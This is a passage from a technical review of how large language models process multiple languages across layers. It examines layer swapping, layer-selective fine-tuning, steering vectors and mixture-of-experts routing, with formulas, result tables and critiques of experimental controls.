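where $u^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate for level $\ell$ and $\oplus$ joins vectors end to end. After step 3, one of the three parts is still specific to the language. The theory therefore also explains why probes can identify the language in the middle layers.

To compare languages, Doshi and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each of $N$ sentences $n$, they found its nearest neighbour $j_A(n)$ among the sentences in language A, and then looked up the rank $r_B$ of that neighbour's translation by distance from the translation of $n$ in language B:

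$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r_B\big(n, j_A(n)\big)$$

The imbalance is close to 0 if the same sentences are neighbours in both languages, and about 1 if the two arrangements are unrelated. It was lowest in the middle layers of small transformers trained on the artificial languages, as predicted. OLMo-3-7B, a real language model, showed the same pattern on English sentences and their Polish translations.

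The OLMo result is a weak test because researchers already knew that similarity usually peaks in the middle layers. A better test is the new prediction that, if each layer carries forward old language-specific estimates, subtracting what is linearly predictable from the previous layer should make translations more similar. Subtracting it did increase similarity in most layers of OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, for both English–Polish and English–Romanian sentence pairs.

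The theory also predicts that similarity between languages should appear only once a network has learned enough rules to reach the shared levels, because networks learn these grammars from the bottom up. Transformers trained on larger samples of the artificial languages showed more similarity. This is consistent with a model learning grammar and copying before translation, but the researchers compared networks trained on different amounts of data, not checkpoints of one network.

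### What the theory explains without translation

In the theory's ideal network, the middle layers arrange sentences from the two languages in similar ways, even though the network stores the languages in separate coordinates and never converts one into the other. Two transformers trained separately, each on one artificial language, showed the same similarity. Neither could have been translating, since it had no training data from the other language. A peak in this kind of similarity is therefore not evidence that a model translates its input into English.

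Patching is harder to explain this way. A vector from a German prompt can only work in a French one if both languages represent the concept along the same directions, and a similar arrangement of neighbours doesn't guarantee that. Doshi and colleagues tested for shared directions by training a probe on one artificial language and using it on the other. The probe worked only if some of the model's training sentences mixed the two languages, and the amount of training data needed was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing. On this account, patching works only if the training text sometimes mixes languages, as it usually does for real models, if only by accident.

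The mixing also affected where similarity peaked. Without mixed sentences, the small transformers found a shortcut that skips the gradual way down, and similarity peaked near the end of the network. The researchers think natural language rules this shortcut out because its sentence structures vary. In further tests, transformers trained on grammars with varying structures did work upwards and then downwards. Even so, a peak in the middle depends on the training data, and having many layers doesn't guarantee it.

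A theory of next-token prediction also has no separate stage for solving a problem. The middle steps it describes only infer what a text is about and what should come next, so it can't explain where a model adds five and six.

This evidence suggests that training produces a gradient more than a set of distinct parts. In the theory, the layer at which processing becomes shared depends on how many levels two languages have in common, so it should come earlier for Spanish and Portuguese than for English and Chinese. If so, no single boundary could separate the input stage from the middle for every language. The two ends of the network become more specialised than the middle, and further training on one language mostly changes the output end. But in the only experiment that measured separately when each block developed, the bottom and middle developed together. That experiment used one small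 model, which translated a third of the words correctly.

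## What layer swapping and layer-selective fine-tuning show

If the stages are replaceable, the layers that handle Swahili input and output could come from one model and the layers that do arithmetic from another. This would be useful because worked mathematics problems are plentiful in English and scarce in Swahili. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*. They combined layers from fine-tuned copies of a single base model, whereas the experiment on pretraining combined checkpoints of one training run.

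### Combining a mathematics copy with a language copy

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The team fine-tuned one copy on English word problems and another on general instruction data in the target language, which included tasks such as translation and question answering but no mathematics. They used 30,000 to 40,000 examples for each copy. The target languages were Swahili, Telugu, Bengali and Japanese.

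The researchers then looked at which weights had changed. In the language copies, the attention blocks of the first and last few layers changed most. In the mathematics copies, the first 16 layers hardly changed, but the changes weren't concentrated in the middle of the network. In one copy, 48% of the rows of a feed-forward matrix in the last layer changed by more than the team's threshold, compared with fewer than 4% in layer 25 and every earlier layer.

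Undoing some of the changes was more informative. When the team restored the first five and last two layers of the mathematics copies to their original weights, the copies kept their improved scores. The large changes in the last two layers had evidently contributed little to mathematics, so the team could take those seven layers from the language copy instead. The rule for layer $l$ of the combined model is

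$$\theta^{(l)} = \begin{cases} \theta^{(l)}_{\text{lang}} & \text{if } l < b \ \text{ or } \ l \geq L-u \\ \theta^{(l)}_{\text{math}} & \text{if } b+t_b \leq l < L-u-t_u \\ \text{an average of the two} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $b$ and $u$ are the numbers of layers taken from the language copy at the input and output ends, and $t_b$ and $t_u$ are the numbers of averaged layers beside them. With $b = 5$, $u = 2$ and two averaged layers on each side, counting from 0, the combined model looks like this:

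| Layers | Source |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | language copy |
| 5–6 | average of both copies |
| 7–27 | mathematics copy |
| 28–29 | average of both copies |
| 30–31 | language copy |

Averaging the two copies worked best for the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores for tokens. This is a little surprising, since these matrices are tied more closely to the words of particular languages than any other part of a model.

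Bandarkar and colleagues added the averaged layers so that no layer would directly receive vectors from one that had been trained separately. They found no statistically significant benefit over using the mathematics copy's layers there. Their explanation is that the copies had not trained long enough to drift apart, and they expect averaging to become necessary after longer training. (The printed pseudocode joins the two conditions for the middle layers with "or" instead of "and". Taken literally, it would never average a layer.)

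Taking three to five layers at the input end and zero to two complete layers at the output end from the language copy gave largely equivalent results. The best settings for Japanese used close to zero layers at the output end. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for a separate output stage, and MGSM barely tests for one anyway because its answers are numbers.

### The MGSM scores

The team kept three checkpoints of each kind of copy, which gave nine pairs to combine for each language. The table shows average scores, and the last column is the mean over the four languages.

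| MGSM score (%) | Swahili | Telugu | Bengali | Japanese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.8 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 33.6 | 24.9 |
| Language copy | 24.7 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 |
| Mathematics copy | 29.5 | 20.1 | 38.3 | 42.7 | 32.7 |
| Average of all layers, best setting | 29.3 | 20.9 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| Layer swap, default setting | 32.4 | 22.7 | 37.1 | 38.5 | 32.7 |
| Layer swap, best setting | 32.8 | 23.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 33.7 |

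The paper's abstract claims an advantage of 10% over the separate copies and other merging methods. These averages show a smaller and less consistent benefit. With the default setting, the swap gained almost three points over the mathematics copy in Swahili and Telugu, but lost 1.2 in Bengali and 4.2 in Japanese, so the two had the same mean. The best settings did a point better, but "best" here means that they scored highest on this same test.

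The Swahili gain of 2.9 points is about seven problems out of 250. Individual swapped models scored between 29.6% and 36.4% in Swahili with the default setting, compared with 27.2% to 32.8% for the mathematics copies. The nine swapped models are not independent trials, because they reuse the same six copies. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the highest scores also favours the swap, because there are nine swapped models and only three mathematics copies.

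For Swahili, fine-tuning one model on the Swahili and mathematics data together gave an average of 32.1%, almost the same as the default swap. TIES-merging, which resolves conflicts between the changes in individual weights before combining them, gave 29.5%. The English scores are better evidence for swapping. The mathematics copy solved 66.2% of the English problems, and the swapped models still solved 64.7% after their outer layers were replaced. Averaging all layers gave 62.0%, and TIES-merging gave 60.1%.

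New outer layers might help because understanding the questions was probably a large part of the difficulty in Telugu. Training on Telugu without any mathematics raised the MGSM score from 12.0% to 20.0%, as much as training on English mathematics did.

An appendix tests whether the outer layers are specific to one language. The team averaged the three mathematics copies, then replaced the outer layers with those from either an average of the three copies for the target language or an average of all twelve language copies. Using the twelve-copy average instead of the target-language average lowered the score from 32.8% to 29.6% in Swahili, from 22.0% to 21.2% in Telugu and from 40.4% to 36.0% in Bengali, but raised it from 39.2% to 41.6% in Japanese. Each figure comes from a single model. The Swahili and Bengali results are consistent with language-specific outer layers, but the Japanese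 result is not.

### Giving a French model English middle layers

Bandarkar and Peng returned to model merging for cross-lingual transfer in 2025. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) applied layer swapping to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They started from the premise that such models usually do worse when they reason in a language such as French instead of English.

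To measure the loss fairly, they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base for each of five languages. Both were trained on the same questions and answers in that language, but one copy's training data had the reasoning in that language and the other's had it in English. They trained each copy on about 10 billion tokens, mostly machine translations of an English dataset, and also trained an English-only copy. The copies that reasoned in their own language scored 1.9 to 3.5 points lower on average across tests of school mathematics, competition mathematics (AIME), science, general knowledge and programming. On AIME, the gap was 5 to 7 points in four languages and 12 in Swahili. Earlier work with far less training data found an average AIME gap of about 19 points.

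Lasbordes and colleagues then compared how fine-tuning had changed each layer in the six copies that reason in the language of their training questions, including the English one. If $\Delta_i$ is the change to one layer in the copy for language $i$, their main measure is the average cosine similarity over the 15 pairs of copies:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

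The cosine similarity between pairs of changes was about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22 of 36 and lower at both ends. The paper also reports that a single direction accounts for 65% to 74% of the variation in those layers. This adds little to the cosine result, because six changes of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.6 would give $(1 + 5 \times 0.6)/6$, or 67%.

They interpret the agreement as a sign of a reasoning core that is largely independent of language. But the six copies all learned from versions of the same examples, so the agreement could reflect the examples' content. Comparing copies trained on different tasks in one language would show how much of the agreement comes from that content.

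For the swap, they replaced layers 13 to 22 of each non-English copy (13 to 20 for Chinese) with the same layers from the English copy. The table gives average scores over the five tests. The last column shows the same calculation for AIME alone.

| Language | Reasoning in that language | After the swap | Reasoning in English | Gap closed, all tests | Gap closed, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 89% | 48% |
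| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 83% | 50% |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 | all | 46% |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 27% | 25% |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 60% | 22% |

The swapped models almost always continued to reason in the target language. The gap was widest on AIME, where the swap closed at most half of it. The averages look better because the swapped models often beat both other copies on easier tests. In Spanish, for example, the swap raised the programming score from 81.0 to 86.2, while the copy that reasoned in English scored 80.4. The swapped Spanish model therefore still trailed on the hardest problems, even though its average gap had closed completely.

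The same procedure on a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, raised the French average from 53.6 to 55.0, compared with 55.5 for reasoning in English. More than half of that gain came from school mathematics. The team reports variation only for the Qwen3-8B models, and only between repeated runs of the same trained model, so it's unclear how much retraining would change the results.

### Moving the window and changing the source

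Lasbordes and colleagues also swapped ten consecutive English layers into the French model at different depths. The model kept reasoning in French when the swapped layers fell within layers 0 to 22, but stopped when they extended further. Swaps confined to early layers improved accuracy little. The intervention therefore affected accuracy at one depth and output language at another, as would be expected if the stages were separable.

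The limit differed by language, however. In the Chinese model, swapping in English layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the reasoning texts switch to English partway through, so the team stopped at layer 20. The model had not lost its output stage altogether, since these texts still began in Chinese. The layers around 21 and 22 seem to be among those that help keep it in Chinese.

In a further test, the middle layers came from the German or Chinese copy. The French model then averaged 72.1 and 72.3 respectively, almost the same as the 72.4 it scored without a swap, so the improvement wasn't a general benefit of mixing two copies. The ten layers fine-tuned on Chinese reasoning also did no measurable harm to the French scores. This is good evidence that the middle layers of these copies are interchangeable.

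Lasbordes and colleagues conclude that the gain comes specifically from the English middle layers. They suggest that these layers could build on representations already close to English. But the English copy also had better training text. It learned from the original dataset, while the other copies learned from translations made in chunks, which made the text somewhat less coherent. Training an English copy on text translated into French and back would help separate the effect of English from the effect of cleaner text.

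Swapping in English layers could also have introduced American assumptions, such as Llama 2's bias toward September as the start of the Japanese school year. Global-PIQA, a commonsense test with many questions about local customs, showed little sign of this. Changes in score ranged from −0.7 points in French to +2.3 in Swahili.

All five non-English copies scored higher when the question was in English, even though they still reasoned in their own language. The difference was 1.3 points for the Spanish copy and 5.5 for the Swahili one. This helps explain why the swap worked less well in Swahili, since new middle layers can't do much if the model has already misinterpreted the question by layer 13.

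### Tuning only the last layers

Selective fine-tuning trains some layers of a model and freezes the rest. If the last layers choose the output language, training them alone should correct a model that answers in the wrong language. Tamo and colleagues tested this on Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B, using 2,500 business exam questions with reasoning in the language of the question. They tuned the last layer of BLOOM and the last two of Qwen, although an appendix gives three for Qwen.

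| Qwen-3-32B, exam questions with English instructions | Answers in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| All layers tuned | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Last layers tuned | 99.6% | 74.4% |
| Random layers tuned | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Tuning only the last few layers, less than a twentieth of the trainable weights, is enough to change the output language. It also raised Qwen's accuracy on English MGSM problems from 66.0% to 95.6%. Better language control can't explain this gain, because Qwen already answered these problems in the right language. The model may have learned to set out its reasoning and answer in the expected form.

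The random layers are a poor control. Qwen solved only 0.4% of the English problems after tuning of those layers alone, but tuning every layer caused no such collapse. The collapse looks more like a failure of training than a sign that only the last layers are suitable. Tuning the same number of adjacent layers at the beginning or in the middle would be a fairer comparison.

Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle-layer vectors for their prompts stayed the same after tuning, which they take as evidence that they had isolated language control in the last layers. But those vectors couldn't have changed, because frozen layers produce the same vectors from the same prompt regardless of changes in later layers.

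BLOOM's results suggest that the tuned layers learned partly to avoid English. The training questions were in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Before tuning, BLOOM answered 99% of English exam questions in English. After tuning with the chosen setting, the share fell to 87.5%, and with some other settings it fell below 50%. If the layers had learned to answer in the language of the question, the share should have stayed near 99%.

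### Choosing a stage for each task

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, proposed a way to find the stage that limits a model on a given task and train only that one. They divide the network by comparing each question with its translation. If $g^k$ is the average cosine similarity between the two last-token vectors at layer $k$, they calculate

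$$\Delta^2 g^k = g^{k+1} - 2g^k + g^{k-1}$$

and end the input stage at the first layer where this changes sign. In one example from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the similarities start at 0.582, 0.640, 0.745 and 0.772. The second differences are +0.047 at layer 1 and −0.078 at layer 2, so the reasoning stage begins at layer 2. Later layers that barely change the vector count as "idle" reasoning layers, and whatever follows them is the output stage.

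This rule finds where the rise in similarity first slows, which may not be where the input stage ends. In the same example, similarity keeps rising to 0.851 at layer 12. Similarity falls from 0.80 at layer 24 to 0.63 at layer 29, so the two languages are already separating, but the method counts all of those layers as idle and only the last two layers as the output stage.

To choose a stage to train, the team rounded the weights of one stage to four bits and measured the loss in accuracy, then repeated the test with everything except that stage rounded. On GSM8K, a set of English school mathematics problems, the two tests pointed to different stages for Llama. Rounding the 20 active reasoning layers did the most damage, but leaving the first two layers unrounded preserved the most accuracy. These differences were about as large as the variation between runs. The first two layers had the best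 combined score, and training only those layers raised accuracy from 50.0% to 74.0%, while training all layers raised it to 67.8%.

That gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning works best where the model does the task. The problems are in English, so the first two layers had nothing to translate. Bandarkar and colleagues, using the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, had restored the first five layers of their mathematics copies without losing the improvement. Tuning very different layers can evidently improve the same skill. Early layers might, for example, represent a problem in a form that later layers already handle well. For the same reason, the gains from tuning PLND neurons don't show that the selected neurons perform the task.

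The other results provide less evidence about stages. On three sets of logic problems, Shao and colleagues tuned 18 to 20 of Llama's 32 layers and 21 or 23 of the 28 in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. This mostly matched or somewhat outperformed tuning every layer, but it involved most of the network. On GSM8K, tuning made Qwen2 worse, whichever layers the team chose.

Tamo and colleagues cite *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Liu and Niehues, 2025) as evidence that making middle-layer representations more alike across languages during fine-tuning improves transfer to other languages. Such a gain would suggest that shared representations are useful, but it wouldn't show that the middle layers are separable from the others, because an objective applied at a middle layer normally trains the layers below it too.

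### Why many swaps would work

Copies of one base model are easy to combine. Let $\theta_0$ be the base weights, and let $\delta_{\text{lang}}$ and $\delta_{\text{math}}$ be the changes from fine-tuning. If these are small, their effects roughly add up:

$$f\left(\theta_0 + \delta_{\text{lang}}^{\text{outer}} + \delta_{\text{math}}^{\text{middle}}\right) \approx f(\theta_0) + J_{\text{outer}}\,\delta_{\text{lang}}^{\text{outer}} + J_{\text{middle}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}^{\text{middle}}$$

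Here $f$ is the model's output, and each $J$ describes how that output responds to small changes in those layers. The formula holds for any division of the layers, so any swap should give a working model. If a swapped model scores well, the swap kept the useful changes. This shows where fine-tuning stored an improvement, but the base model could still use all its layers for both language and mathematics.

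The Llama 3.1 experiment fits this description well because the team trained with very small steps. Lasbordes and colleagues used a learning rate at least 250 times higher and far more text, so the approximation is less likely to hold for their models. Their swaps still worked without averaged layers, which is evidence against the expectation that longer training would make averaging necessary.

The formula also shows why averaging all layers is a weak baseline. An equal average of two copies halves every change, while a swap keeps the selected changes at full strength. A fairer comparison, which the published tables don't include, would add both sets of changes to the base model in full.

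| Control | Bandarkar and colleagues | Lasbordes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Other layer splits | similar results within a narrow range | accuracy and output language depend on the window |
| Averaging all layers | lower mean than the swap | not reported |
| Layers from another source | mixed-language outer layers worse in three of four languages | German or Chinese middle layers bring no gain |
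| Original base layers put back | mathematics gains remain | not reported |
| Reversed swap | not reported | not reported |

A reversed swap would take the outer layers from the mathematics copy and the middle layers from the language copy. If it scored as well as the original swap, the choice of layers wouldn't matter. That is unlikely for Llama 3.1, because the gains in the restored mathematics copies didn't depend on the outer layers. Nobody reports the corresponding test for the language copy, so we don't know whether its gains depend on its outer layers.

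The most useful addition to the Qwen experiment would be to put the original base layers back in the window. Two changes from the base weights with equal length and a cosine of 0.6 are about 0.9 of that length apart, so the English middle layers are nearly as far from the French ones as the base layers are. If restoring the base layers lowered the French scores, the fine-tuned middle layers would be doing something that the German and Chinese layers can also do. If it didn't, the harmless German and Chinese swaps would provide little evidence about a shared reasoning stage.

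The cuts themselves also disagree. The table includes the boundaries that Zhao and colleagues chose for deactivation.

| Study | Model | Total layers | Layers at the input end | Layers at the output end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Vicuna-7b | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7b | 32 | 6 | 3 |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 3–5 | 0–2 |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 2 | 2 |
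| Lasbordes and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 13 | 13, or 15 for Chinese |

Some of this variation must come from the models and from the purpose of each cut. For instance, the Qwen window was the best of a few ten-layer options, and the team didn't search for the exact edges of a stage. But swapping three, four or five layers at the input end works almost equally well, so the swap can't be used to locate a boundary there. The clearest limit in these experiments is at the output end of the Qwen models, and even that differs between French and Chinese.

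## What steering the middle layers shows

Steering changes a model's vectors during a run and, unlike layer swapping, leaves its weights alone. Lu and colleagues' translation and recall vectors raised accuracy on factual questions, while Mondal and colleagues found no consistent benefit from fixing the values of language-specific neurons. The staged account predicts that when a model is working on the tennis-ball problem in Swahili, pushing its middle-layer vectors towards those for English text should make the arithmetic more reliable, as long as the late layers can still turn the result into Swahili. The same push in the first or last layers should help less, and a push away from English should make the arithmetic less reliable.

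### Towards English and back

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, built their method on this prediction. They had a model answer 100 mathematics problems in English and again in the target language. Write $h(R_E(x))$ and $h(R_T(x))$ for the vectors at the last token of the two responses to problem $x$. The first steering vector is their average difference:

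$$v_r = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[h(R_E(x)) - h(R_T(x))\big]$$

At every step of writing, they add this vector to the latest token's vector in one layer, then rescale the result to its original length:

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha_1 v_r, \qquad \tilde{h} = \hat{h}\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|\hat{h}\|}$$

In two dimensions, if $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and the added vector is $(5, 2)$, the sum is $(8, 6)$, which has length 10. Rescaling this to the original length of 5 gives $(4, 3)$. Only the direction of $h$ has changed, so later layers receive an input of the usual size.

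A few layers later, they add a second vector in the same way to bring back the target language. This vector is the difference between the last-token vectors of two short instructions, one asking in the target language for an answer in that language, and one asking in English for an answer in English. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the first vector worked best near layer 20 with a strength of 1, and the second near layer 23 with a strength of 0.75.

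Li and colleagues tested three text models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) and three that also accept images, on four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions in eight languages. They report that accuracy rose by an average of 5.5 points overall and 7.5 points in Thai and Swahili, and that the share of replies in the right language rose by 3.8 points. On MGSM, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 67.9% to 71.0%, compared with 69.9% for a prompting method.

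The most useful results come from adding only the first vector. The table shows average accuracy across seven languages for Qwen2.5-7B on MGSM and for its image-reading counterpart on a translated version of MathVista, a set of questions about pictures and diagrams.

| | MGSM accuracy | Replies in the right language | MathVista accuracy | Replies in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% | 94.1% |
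| First vector only | 71.3% | 26.2% | 59.5% | 30.0% |
| Both vectors | 70.0% | 92.7% | 56.8% | 95.5% |

With only the first vector, the models mostly stopped replying in the target language, so at least part of the benefit may have come from writing the solution in English. When the second vector restored the target language, about 70% of the gain remained on both tests. In Thai, the second vector raised the share of replies in Thai from 7.9% to 99.2% and lowered the MGSM score by only 0.4 points. A model can therefore benefit from the first vector without writing in English, as the staged account predicts.

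Most of the MGSM scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 250, so the test seems to have included the 100 problems that supplied the vectors. The ablation doesn't test the second vector alone or a random vector of the same size. Layer 20 of 28, at a relative depth of 0.71, is also late for a stage that is supposed to solve the problem. If the first vector works by making the computation more English, it can help much only in the three layers between the two additions.

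Li and colleagues also reversed the first vector, so that it pointed away from English, and added it in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The average MGSM score was 70.9%, almost the same as the 71.0% from steering towards English and back. To explain this, they suggest that non-English questions drift towards English in the early layers, which distorts their meaning. That explanation is hard to reconcile with MWork, in which the early layers' role is to turn the input into English. The result may not be general, because the same reversed vector lowered the image-reading model's MathVista average from 52.0% to 48.1%.

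### Removing a language without adding English

A vector that points from Thai to English does two things at once. If $\mu_T$ and $\mu_E$ are the average vectors for the two languages and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over many languages, then

$$\mu_E - \mu_T = (\mu_E - \bar{\mu}) - (\mu_T - \bar{\mu})$$

The first term adds what is distinctive about English, and the second removes what is distinctive about Thai. Either could cause the gain.

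*When Less Language is More* tests removing the language-specific component on its own, which helped reasoning most in the middle layers. This fits a shared concept space better than an English pivot, because the model improved without a push towards English. However, if the shared space already lies close to English, as Wendler and colleagues argue for Llama 2, removing a Thai component, for example, also moves the vector closer to English. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare removal with an equally large push towards another well-resourced language.

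### Moving English examples towards the question's language

Prompts often contain a few solved examples in English followed by a question in another language. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, asked whether steering could reduce the mismatch. Their vector points from English to the language of the question:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{h}_i^{\,T} - \bar{h}_i^{\,E}\right), \qquad h'_p = h_p + \alpha v$$

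Here $\bar{h}_i^{\,E}$ and $\bar{h}_i^{\,T}$ are averages over all tokens in two versions of the same six questions and answers, and $p$ runs over the positions being steered. For mathematics, the worked reasoning is in English in both versions, so the averages differ mainly because of the questions.

The researchers divided each test set into separate parts for building vectors, choosing settings (validation) and final testing. For every language, they tried all 96 combinations of six layers (5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30), four steering strengths and four sets of token positions (the examples, the last token before the question, the question, or the whole prompt). They kept the combination that scored best on the validation part, or left the model unsteered if none helped.

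| Average accuracy | MGSM, 12 languages | XNLI, 14 languages | MSVAMP, 9 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 61.0% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered | 65.9% | 64.3% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples in the question's language | 68.2% | 65.0% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 69.0% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, steered | 71.8% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unsteered | 81.6% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
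| Qwen2.5-14B, steered | 84.2% | 74.7% | 83.9% |

MSVAMP is another set of arithmetic word problems. The MGSM scores are all multiples of 1/84, so each language was evidently tested on 84 problems, and a gain of 4.9 points is about four more correct answers. Results for single languages are therefore very noisy, but the average is more reliable. Over three random seeds, the mean gain on Llama was 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 7.8.

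Validation most often selected layer 5 of Llama's 32 for the two arithmetic tests and layer 10 for XNLI. On MGSM, steering only the examples gave the best average, 64.8%, compared with 63.9% for steering only the question. The method therefore works best when it moves English text away from English in fairly early layers. Translating the examples into the question's language with the same model worked about as well, at 66.1%. The important factor seems to be that the examples resemble the question, whichever language they share.

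This shows that accuracy can improve without moving anything towards English, and that a layer chosen for accuracy need not be a middle one. It doesn't directly contradict the staged account. If the early layers convert Swahili into a shared form, examples that look more like Swahili at layer 5 may go through the same conversion as the question.

It's less clear that the vector represents only a language. Each language's own vector gave 65.9% on MGSM, the vector of its nearest neighbour 63.6%, that of the most distant language 62.1%, and random vectors of equal length 62.4%. So about 3.4 points of the 4.9-point gain depend on using the right language. However, vectors built from ordinary translated sentences reached only 62.0% on MGSM and lowered the XNLI score from 61.4% without steering to 58.9%. Transfer between tasks was also irregular. In Qwen2.5-7B, XNLI vectors improved MGSM as much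 as MGSM's own vectors did, but MGSM vectors did not improve MSVAMP on average, although both tests consist of arithmetic word problems.

### How a mixture of experts routes each language

In many recent models, each feed-forward block is a mixture of experts. Instead of one large network, the block contains many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score, keeps the set $S$ with the highest scores, and converts those scores into weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The block's output is then

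$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, f_i(h)$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$. This makes it easy to see which parts of the network handle Swahili and English tokens, and researchers can steer by changing the router's scores instead of the residual stream.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared routing for FLORES sentences and their translations in four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. (Lucas Bandarkar also led the layer-swapping study of Llama 3.1.) They averaged the router's weights over the tokens of a sentence, which gives one distribution over experts for each language. They then measured how far apart the distributions $q_E$ and $q_T$ were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

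$$D(q_E, q_T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q_E \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q_T \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_E + q_T)$$

where KL is the standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is 0 if both languages use the same experts equally. They also adjusted it for the tendency of routing to become more concentrated in later layers.

Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in between. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, it appeared only for languages the model could partly process, such as French and Chinese. Languages routed more like English in the middle layers had higher scores on Belebele. The correlation between divergence from English and accuracy was −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in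 GPT-OSS. Routing for Bambara, which the models hardly understand, differed greatly from routing for English in all layers.

The same plots with Chinese or French as the reference looked similar but slightly flatter. This suggests that well-learned languages converge on common experts, with English somewhat closer to the centre. This evidence isn't independent of the earlier evidence on similarity, because the router's only input is the token's vector, so two languages with similar vectors will also have similar routing.

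To test whether shared routing helps, Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts that were active much more often on English mathematics problems than on general English sentences. They then made the router more likely to select these experts when the model worked on MGSM in other languages, and did the same with experts specialised in medicine for medical exam questions. This brought gains of 1–2% across three models and more than 15 languages. A Bengali MGSM score rose from 77.6% to 82.4%. Promoting experts outside the middle layers, or experts specialised in other languages, made the models worse.

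This result is the clearest evidence from steering that depth matters, but it is weaker evidence about English. The promoted experts differ from the others because they are used for mathematics, and English was only the language in which the researchers found them. The contrast with other layers may also arise simply because mathematics and general text use different experts mainly in the middle layers. Elsewhere, there are fewer real mathematics experts to promote, and overriding a router that already chooses well would be expected to hurt performance.

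### Removing a language's own experts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested the stages by removing experts. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B and called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of its use:

$$\frac{p_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p_i^{(\ell')}} > \theta$$

Here $p_i^{(\ell)}$ is the fraction of tokens in language $\ell$ that the router sends to expert $i$. Exclusive experts were common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle. The researchers then blocked the router from selecting a language's exclusive experts in one part of the network at a time, and measured MGSM accuracy in that language.

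| Experts removed from | Bengali | Swahili | German | English | Average, eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 84.8% | 54.8% | 88.8% | 92.8% | 84.5% |
| early layers | 53.6% | 6.8% | 85.6% | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| middle layers | 84.0% | 48.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 83.6% |
| late layers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 90.4% | 94.4% | 78.4% |

Removing other languages' experts lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average in the early layers and 0.3 elsewhere, so the damage was mostly limited to the language whose experts were removed. The damage also differed by layer depth. In a Chinese example, the model misunderstood the question without its early experts and mixed languages in its reply without its late ones. These results are closer than Zhao and colleagues' output-stage results to the selective damage that separable stages require.

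The middle layers are harder to judge because they contain few exclusive experts, so removing those experts could hardly have a large effect. The heavy losses in Bengali and Swahili also partly reflect the number of experts removed, since these two languages relied on exclusive experts more than languages such as German did. Removing the late experts lowered Swahili accuracy by 34 points, even though an MGSM answer is only a number. The model writes its working in Swahili before it answers, so a fault in the output stage can spoil the reasoning that follows.

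Chen and colleagues also steered routing in the middle layers towards shared experts associated with the model's dominant languages (English and Chinese). They report consistent gains, which were larger for languages related to the source language. This suggests that English is not the only route to better reasoning, because if it were, relatedness to the source language should matter much less.

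### Gains across a wide range of layers

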